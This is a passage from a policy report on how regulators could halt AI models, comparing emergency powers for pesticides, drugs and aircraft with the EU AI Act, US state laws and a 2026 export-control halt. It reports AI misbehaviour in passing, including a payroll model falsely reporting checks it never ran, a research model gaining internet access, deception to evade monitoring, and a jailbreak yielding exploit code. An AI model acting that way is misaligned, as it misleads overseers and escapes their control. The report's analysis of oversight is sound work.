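Another objection is that a developer writing its own safety case will look for reasons to think the system is safe. In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably met a hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier, but it had failed to identify the danger properly.

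The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the disaster in 2009 and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who worked on it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open. QinetiQ was supposed to check the work independently, but it approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

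AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a model that has been on the market for months without a reported disaster. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, so they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Most practitioners think they work, according to Buhl and colleagues, but many of those practitioners are paid to write them.

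Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, so that people would use them to think about danger. A developer could also publish its unresolved doubts. In the small case above, for example, the most informative line describes how weak the evidence about the model's tendencies is.

Outside reviewers help if they have time and access. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommended safeguards, company leaders could approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.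 It clearly improves on METR's six-day visit after the Hugging Face incident, but it does not give the assessors the power to stop a model.

QinetiQ's failure suggests that a reviewer also needs a specific task. A regulator could give a second team the same access as the developer and ask it to write the strongest case against deployment. Before the developer put the payroll model on sale, such a team might well have tried breaking the tool that runs the checks.

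## Emergency orders: stopping first and proving later

Writing and checking a safety case takes weeks at least, and a contested hearing can take years. Many US laws therefore let officials stop something first and prove their case later. A provisional order can rest on fairly weak evidence but is supposed to last only a short time, and the government needs stronger proof to make it permanent. Under some of these laws, the agency issues the order itself and the company can challenge it afterward. Under others, the agency has to persuade a judge first, and the product stays in use until the judge agrees.

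### Two steps in government contracting

The rules for excluding companies from federal contracts show the two steps most clearly. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Causes for suspension* lets an agency suspend a contractor it suspects, "upon adequate evidence", of misconduct such as fraud or falsifying records. Under section 9.407-1, the agency must also find that it needs to act immediately to protect the government's interest. Debarment, which usually excludes a company for up to three years, requires stronger evidence. Unless a court has already convicted the company or ruled against it, the agency generally has to prove the misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence, as SamSearch's *Debarment* explains.

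Officials judge whether evidence is adequate by considering how much there is, how credible it is, whether anything corroborates it and what they can reasonably infer from it. The Friday file would do well on this test because it contains 14 transcripts and the logs confirm that the checks never ran. A regulator with these rules could suspend the payroll model on Friday, but at 40% the regulator could not yet debar it.

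A suspension normally ends after 12 months if the government has not started legal proceedings, or after 18 if the Justice Department asks for more time. Contracts already under way can continue. An AI regulator could similarly stop new sales while existing customers keep using the model and check its work. However, a 12-month limit is much too long, because the developer may replace the model within the year.

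The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Debarment, Suspension, and Ineligibility* allows debarment and suspension only to protect the government, never to punish. Once an agency has established a cause for debarment, the contractor has to show that it is now responsible enough to keep working. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), the government is rewriting the whole regulation, so the details may change.

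The analogy to procurement is limited. When the government suspends a supplier, it is acting as a customer, and the company can still sell to everyone else. An order that takes a model off the market does more damage to the developer, so a court might well expect more evidence for it.

### Pesticides and "imminent hazard"

EPA licenses pesticides under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). It can cancel a license after a hearing, which it expects to take at least 18 months. If the pesticide is an "imminent hazard", EPA can suspend the license in the meantime, after offering the manufacturer a faster hearing. In an emergency, it can suspend the license before any hearing.

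Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*, the manufacturer has five days to request the faster hearing, which must normally begin within five days of the request. Officials have 17 days to decide after the evidence closes. If EPA has already issued an emergency order, only the agency and the manufacturer take part, though others affected can file briefs. In the Friday case, the outside team that found the false reports could speak at the hearing only if the regulator called team members as witnesses.

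Courts judge whether a hazard is "imminent" by how long the ordinary procedure takes. A pesticide is an imminent hazard if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it will cause serious harm before EPA could finish canceling its license, which usually takes a year or two. For emergency orders, one court applied the same test to the three or four months that a suspension hearing requires. Suppose a pesticide has a 2% chance each month of causing a serious poisoning. The chance is about 30% over 18 months but only 6% over three, so the same danger might justify a suspension but not an emergency order. Faster procedures would therefore reduce both an agency's emergency power and its need for that power.

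EPA proposed canceling two insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane, in November 1974. In July 1975, it moved to suspend most uses, citing new evidence that they caused cancer. The hearing judge recommended against suspension because he was "hesitantly unwilling" to find that the chemicals conclusively caused cancer in laboratory animals. Twelve days later, the head of EPA overruled him for demanding conclusive proof when a probable showing was enough.

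Judge Leventhal upheld the suspension in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977). EPA had five studies in mice and one in rats, and surveys had found traces of the chemicals in the body fat of more than 90% of Americans. Other scientists disputed the animal studies, but EPA's support from respectable scientists was enough for a preliminary decision.

The manufacturer also bore the burden of persuasion. Under EPA's rule, the agency had to present its evidence first, and the manufacturer then had to show that the product was safe. Leventhal accepted this partly because he thought "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) meant only the burden of production. The Supreme Court rejected that reading 17 years later in *Greenwich Collieries*. EPA's rule can probably survive that decision, because Leventhal also found that FIFRA itself makes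 the manufacturer establish safety, and the APA allows other statutes to assign the burden of proof differently.

EPA's most recent emergency order came 11 years after it first asked for the evidence. According to the Federal Register (2024), EPA told the manufacturer AMVAC in 2013 to study how DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions, affects thyroid hormones in developing animals. AMVAC delivered the full study in August 2022. Hormone levels in fetal rats changed at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, while their mothers showed no harm at ten times that dose. EPA estimated that some workers were getting up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day, and feared that their children might be born with lasting brain damage. In August 2024, it banned all sale and use of DCPA, effective immediately.

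AMVAC had stopped selling DCPA four months earlier and had offered stricter instructions for its use. EPA replied that it could not enforce a voluntary promise and that farmers still had supplies. An AI developer that promises to withhold a model can likewise change its mind, and an order against further sales would not stop customers from running copies they have already downloaded.

EPA must also consider what users would lose. In 1986, it issued an emergency order against another weedkiller, dinoseb, with limited information about its benefits, according to a later Justice Department brief. The Ninth Circuit faulted EPA for this in *Love v. Thomas*. In the DCPA order, EPA therefore assessed the benefits crop by crop and found them high for growers of kale and bok choy but low for most others. An AI regulator would have trouble making a similar assessment in three days unless it already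 knew which hospitals, banks and payroll offices depended on which models.

### Phenformin

Under drug law, only the secretary of health can immediately suspend a drug's approval on the ground that the drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health". Congress added this power in 1962, and nobody used it until 1977.

The drug was phenformin, which diabetics took to control their blood sugar. It sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market. A consumer group petitioned for an immediate suspension the following April, and the secretary, Joseph Califano, ordered one on July 25.

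FDA officials estimated that phenformin was killing between four and 60 patients a month, and that the ordinary procedure would take another six to 12 months. Califano did not need a more precise figure, because even four deaths a month was a strong reason to act when most patients had other treatments.

Seven doctors and six patients sued, but in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) the judge refused to block the suspension. He borrowed the test from pesticide law and rejected the argument that "imminent" meant a crisis. The plaintiffs also pointed out that much of the data was old. The judge replied that old data could still reveal an imminent hazard if officials had only recently worked out how large the hazard was. This would matter for AI, because a developer or regulator may find serious misconduct by searching months-old logs, as Anthropic did.

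Califano's order gave patients 90 days to switch to other treatments before it took full effect, and it let a small number who needed phenformin keep getting it. The FDA estimated that between 12 and 180 people would have died during those 90 days if nobody had stopped taking the drug sooner. The judge still thought the arrangement reasonable, because stopping abruptly could also harm patients.

### Asking a judge

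Workplace inspectors have less power than the health secretary. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must warn the workers and the employer, and recommend that the secretary of labor go to federal court. The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before ordinary enforcement can remove it. A judge can issue an order without hearing the employer, but it lasts at most five days. Mine inspectors, by contrast, can order miners out of a dangerous area without going to court.

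Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) also lets EPA go to court over a chemical that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury". As with pesticides, the risk counts as imminent if the injury is likely to happen before EPA could finish an ordinary rule.

| Power | Who gives the order | What justifies it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a federal contractor | Agency | Adequate evidence of misconduct, and a need to act immediately | Usually 12 months without legal proceedings |
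| FIFRA emergency order | EPA | Substantial likelihood of serious harm within three or four months | Expires after 90 days unless EPA moves to cancel |
| Suspending a drug | Secretary of health | Imminent hazard to public health | The company can have an expedited hearing |
| FAA emergency order | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The agency's opinion that an air safety emergency requires immediate action | The agency must begin a proceeding at once |
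| OSH Act, section 13 | Federal judge | Death or serious harm that ordinary enforcement would be too slow to prevent | Five days if the employer had no chance to respond |
| TSCA, section 7 | Federal judge | Imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury | Whatever the judge decides |

The pesticide test probably wouldn't justify halting the payroll model. By the earlier rough estimate, the model would claim about 100 checks it never did in three months, and a few of those might hide a mistake in someone's pay. Harm is likely enough to meet the test, but a wrong salary that the company can correct is hardly serious. It would be much easier to justify halting the same model if it were checking dosages in a pharmacy.

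The two routes differ mainly in who suffers from delay. When the EPA suspends a pesticide before a hearing, a lawsuit does not lift the suspension, and the judge asks only whether the order was arbitrary or broke the required procedures. The manufacturer loses sales while it waits. When the government must go to court first, the public stays exposed while lawyers prepare the case. Judges can act within hours, and they protect companies from officials who want to punish an opponent. But an agency may hesitate to bring weak evidence to a judge, even when the law would let the judge act on it.

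### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines how pilots should respond. The planes kept flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

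In early December, the FAA estimated that leaving the software as it was would lead to about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 in 100 crews reacted correctly. The agency expected the fleet to reach 4,800 planes over 45 years. The House transportation committee made the estimate public a year later.

An average of one crash every three years is terrible for an airliner, but it probably looked less urgent in a winter when only a few hundred of the planes were flying. The estimate also assumed that 99 in 100 crews could handle the failure. If far fewer could, the next crash was likely to come much sooner. The Lion Air crash was evidence of this, since it happened only 17 months after the model entered airline service.

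On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS activated again, killing 157 people. China grounded the model on March 11, and the European Union grounded it on March 12. That day, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues" and that other countries had not supplied data to justify a grounding. The FAA grounded the model on March 13, after refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two flights had followed a similar course.

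The regulators had seen much the same evidence but placed the burden of proof differently. After two similar crashes, China and Europe wanted a reason to let the plane keep flying, while the FAA wanted a reason to ground it. The law did not require the FAA to wait, because the agency could act once it was of the opinion that there was an emergency.

According to a 2023 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the plane sooner. An unfinished analysis estimated a 25% chance of another crash within 60 days. At that rate, waiting three days added about a 1.4% risk of a crash, so the delay in March was probably a much smaller mistake than the decision to keep the plane flying all winter. The analysis never went through management review because the agency lacked detailed flight data. That is a bad reason to set aside an estimate in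 an emergency, when detailed data are usually missing.

The 2019 grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States, partly because investigators and regulators kept finding things to fix. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 planes the next day, and airlines began flying them again about three weeks later, after inspections the agency had specified. A halt can be that short when officials know what to check. Halting a misaligned model would be more like the 2019 case, since nobody yet has a standard inspection for misalignment.

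### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses. Six women had developed rare blood clots in the brain after vaccination, and one had died. The recommendation was not a legal order, but vaccination sites followed it almost everywhere.

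The six cases among 6.8 million were fewer than one per million, but they were strong evidence that the vaccine was the cause. The women had clots together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. This combination is extremely unusual, and doctors in Europe had just seen it after AstraZeneca's similar vaccine. The six cases were much weaker evidence of how large the risk was or who faced it. Doctors also needed a warning, because the usual treatment for clots could make these patients worse.

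The agencies lifted the pause ten days later, with a warning added to the vaccine. By then they knew of 15 cases, all in women, among almost 8 million doses. For women under 50, the rate was about seven per million. The CDC estimated that a million doses would prevent about six deaths from COVID-19 if given to women in that age group, and far more if given to older people. In May 2022, after 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take a different COVID-19 vaccine.

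Critics said the pause frightened people away from vaccination, but surveys by KFF, a health research organization, suggest that the damage was mostly limited to the paused vaccine. Late that April, 46% of adults were confident that it was safe, compared with 69% for each of the other two. The share who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible rose slightly, from 61% in March to 64%, though a survey cannot show how many more would have been willing without the pause. The daily number of shots in the United States peaked at about the time of the pause and then fell, but most of the people who were eager for a shot had already had one, so the timing does not show that the pause caused the decline.

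The pause also caused little disruption in the United States because the vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses given there. South Africa paused too, although it risked much more disruption because it was then relying on the vaccine to protect health workers.

### How emergency powers fail

Officials sometimes apply the standard of proof for a final decision to a provisional one. The hearing judge in the heptachlor case did this when he looked for conclusive proof, and the FAA came close to it in March 2019. Courts can also read the law narrowly. In 2020, workers at a Pennsylvania meat plant sued to make the secretary of labor act against the risk of COVID-19 there. A federal judge dismissed the case because he read section 13 as letting workers sue only if an inspector had found an imminent danger and the secretary had refused to go to court.

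The word "imminent" fits misalignment poorly, because a model that breaks into another company's systems only when it gets an impossible task may do so tomorrow or next year. It helps to count harm as imminent if it would occur before the ordinary procedure could finish, but a regulator would still have to show that serious harm is substantially likely within that time. A 2% chance of a catastrophe would not normally be enough, even if the cost formula supported a halt.

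Temporary orders can also become permanent without anyone proving the case for them. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration used another "imminent hazard" power to impose a two-year ban on a class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Nobody had tested most of them, and some might have been harmless or medically useful. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. Fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, so few politicians wanted to be responsible for letting the ban lapse. Officials deciding whether to let a halted AI model return would have a similar incentive to keep it halted, because the public would blame them for a disaster but would rarely notice the loss of a useful product.

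An emergency order can remain in force past its time limit. FIFRA's 90-day limit only requires EPA to issue a notice that it intends to cancel the license. After that, the suspension can continue through the whole cancellation procedure on the original evidence. A 45-day limit on halting an AI model would be more effective if an extension required new test results and a finding at a higher standard of proof.

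The opposite problem is that officials rarely use some of these powers. EPA (1983) announced an emergency order against the soil fumigant EDB, and an order against dinoseb followed in 1986. According to EPA (2024), the DCPA order was the first such order in almost 40 years. Phenformin seems to be the only drug that a secretary of health has suspended as an imminent hazard. In the 1980s, the same consumer group asked for a second suspension, this time of two arthritis drugs linked to fatal blood disorders. The secretary took seven months to refuse and asked for new labels instead, according to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. EPA has also rarely gone to court under section 7 of TSCA.

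A rarely used power may still be useful, since companies often withdraw a product when they expect an order. AMVAC, for example, stopped selling DCPA before EPA acted. But when a power is rarely used, officials lack recent examples to follow. In 2024, EPA had to rely on a 1979 district court decision to explain what counts as a pesticide emergency.

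## Current powers to stop an AI model

Few governments have written emergency powers for AI models like those described so far for pesticides, drugs and aircraft. The European Union can make a developer withdraw a model but does not seem to have done so yet. The US government has no law for this purpose, but in June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. As far as the public knows, officials were worried about misuse of the models, not misalignment. Developers themselves have halted models after signs of misalignment.

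### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those that are among the most capable and could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider, usually the developer, can argue that its model is an exception but has to substantiate the argument. Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, so the EU has to act to take one off the market.

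Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider is obeying the Act, if the provider's documents are not enough to tell. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. METR had no such right when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

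Article 93 then lets the Commission request measures from the provider "where necessary and appropriate".

| Measure | Further condition in the text |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with the Act's basic duties, such as documentation | None |
| Mitigation of a risk | The evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |

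Read literally, the text allows the Commission to request a recall whenever it judges one necessary, but to request mitigation only when there is serious and substantiated concern. A court would probably not accept that reading, given the EU's principle of proportionality and the judgments on feed antibiotics. The Commission would therefore probably need at least as much evidence for a recall as for mitigation, though nobody knows how much more.

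"Serious and substantiated concern" is a fairly low standard. It doesn't require a finding that the risk is real, but it does require evidence that others can examine, much like the minimum in *Pfizer*. In the Friday case, the 14 transcripts would probably substantiate a concern that the model misreports its work. But they would hardly show a systemic risk if only a few hundred companies used the payroll product. If the underlying model also ran in hospitals and banks across the EU, the same transcripts might be enough to show one.

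The Commission has to justify the measure it requests, so it bears the burden of persuasion. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. Under those rules, the Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible. A regulator that had to act in less than ten working days would need to rely on this exception. The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" before requesting a measure. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

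Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can probably also challenge the measure itself in court, but the measure stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced any request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That is weak evidence about its willingness to do so, since four months leaves little time for an evaluation and a hearing. Its power to withdraw concerns models on the market, so it probably would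 not have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

European officials have halted AI services under other laws. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on the data and did not check users' ages. Within two weeks it published a list of what OpenAI had to change, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. The order is an example of a halt that began quickly and had public conditions for lifting it, though it did not concern misalignment.

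### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to describe their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. One kind of reportable incident that directly concerns misalignment is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. Lower-stakes deception, such as false reports about payroll checks, would not count either, because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

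SB 53 gives no official the power to order a halt after California receives a report. The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A developer that promises to withdraw a model under certain conditions therefore sets its own standard, and the state has to prove that the developer violated it. The penalty is small for these companies, since the framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

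The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further, barring large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Like SB 1047, the ban would have left the burden of proof on the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and their amendments removed the ban. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, instead requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

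Illinois's SB 315 also mainly requires disclosure and reporting. Such laws are easier to pass because legislators don't have to decide how much risk is too much. States also have few staff who could test a frontier model, and Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. The reports could still supply the evidence for halting a model under another law.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It requires agencies to design a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials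 to choose those partners. Under the order's own terms, its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licensing.

Misalignment is not a criterion in this test. The test would cover a reliably honest model that hacks very well, but not a deceptive one with modest hacking skills.

The order also contains no standard for blocking a release, since the review is voluntary. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what happens if officials don't finish testing within the 30 days, or if they and the developer disagree about a fix. As the order is written, the developer can release the model in either case. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation.

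Agencies finished the framework for the review at the start of August, but the White House did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed it was finished but gave no details of its contents. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) reports one detail, an exemption for cheaper open models. These are the hardest to halt later because users have their own copies.

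The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as one of the open questions.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners working on cybersecurity. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

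*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

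According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same problem to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check it because those models were available to them.

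Officials gave a more serious account, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a third explanation, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

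Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers at the center have since tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. It is not publicly known whether the center had assessed the jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter.

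The halt ended in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5, after his department evaluated "diversion risks" and he decided the safeguards were appropriate. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing them.

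The cost formula can justify a short halt on weak evidence if a model might help people attack hospitals or power grids. But Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice".

### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the halt was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Such letters are common for computer chips, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, none had been this broad.

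An unacceptable risk must be proved, like the "material risk" in the Friday case, and the rule sets no standard for how sure officials must be that the risk exists. Such a claim would be easier to defend about users in China than about Anthropic's Canadian employees.

The government's weakest point is its claim that remote use of a model is an export. When someone abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export in itself, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access amounts to handing over the technology, because foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. It finds this a considerable stretch,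 because people can also reconstruct source code from ordinary software, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that software as an export.

No court seems to have ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the judge may have nothing left to decide.

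### Who approves a release?

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models before their general release. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases by private companies (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a reprint of CNBC's report).

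The denial is hard to reconcile with what other officials have said. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

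OpenAI has acted as if it needed government approval. On June 26, it released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without any law behind it. The center is a liberal think tank and strongly critical of Trump, but its description fits the events. The White House may be right that no developer legally needs its approval, but after June a developer would take a large risk by releasing a model against the administration's wishes.

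### Contesting an unpublished standard

To contest a halt, a developer needs to know which claim to rebut. Anthropic had strong evidence against one possible reason for the halt, but that evidence was useless against another.

| Claim the government may have relied on | Anthropic's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can bypass one of the safeguards | Conceded, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak | Halt |
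| The bypass helps attackers more than rival models do | Eight other models produced the same exploit | No halt |
| A bypass could open up all of the model's hacking abilities | No tester had found such a method | Depends on who bears the burden |

Anthropic was in effect arguing that a halt is pointless if the replacement is equally dangerous. That argument is good if officials were worried about the exploit in Amazon's report, but not if they were worried about abilities that only Mythos had, because the rival models would then have been much safer replacements. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the settlement produced no published standard for what triggered the halt or what ended it. The next developer therefore cannot tell whether a filter that blocks 99% of attempts is good enough, or whether 90% would have been.

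The letter also shifted the burden to Anthropic. As of Friday evening, the company had to apply for a license to offer Fable 5, which had required no permission that morning.

Going to court would have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its usual grounds for judicial review and its rule that the proponent of an order bears the burden of proof. The remaining arguments are that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, and a court could decide those without considering whether the model was dangerous. A developer cannot rely on Executive Order 14409 either, because it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

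A company that hopes to release another model in a few months also has good reason not to sue the officials who may decide whether it can. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and a customer brought the lawsuit.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out that a grudge against Anthropic influenced the Fable 5 decision. In February, the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on the military's use of its models, and a federal judge found this to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the decision. If the government had published its evidence and a standard, outsiders could have checked whether it would treat a rival's model the same way.

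Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public description of a serious jailbreak would help attackers. But the government could publish the claim it has to prove and how sure it must be, and show the technical details only to the developer and a judge.

### China

In China, every AI service offered to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the national internet regulator before launch, so the developer carries the initial burden of proof. Developers had completed this process for more than 700 large models by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. Under rules from 2023, authorities can also order a provider to suspend its service for serious violations.

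China has published more of its standard than the White House has. Under a 2024 technical document, a model should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. But much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, so a model could pass easily and still deceive its users about whether it had done a task.

### Developers' own halts

Developers can stop their own models on any evidence they like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had unintentionally made the model flatter users excessively. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its measurements and trials with users looked good. Afterward, OpenAI in effect lowered its standard of proof for halting a release by promising to act on such impressions even when measurements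 and user trials look good.

OpenAI has also halted work on unreleased models. On August 18, 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.

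The September pause is the closest real example of the kind of halt this report considers. OpenAI stopped without waiting to establish why the model had gone online or whether it would do serious harm. It resumed 11 days later, after changing the conditions.

A developer will usually want more evidence than a regulator should, because it bears most of the loss from pausing its own training but only part of the harm if a dangerous model escapes. If a missed danger would do ten times as much harm to society as a false halt, a halt is justified once the probability of danger exceeds about 9%. If only a tenth of that harm would fall on the developer, in lawsuits and lost customers, its own threshold is 50%. OpenAI's pauses suggest that a company may halt on less evidence than this, at least after a public disaster. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and neither the state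 laws nor Executive Order 14409 would have let an official keep the training halted.

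## Two American bills on blocking a dangerous model

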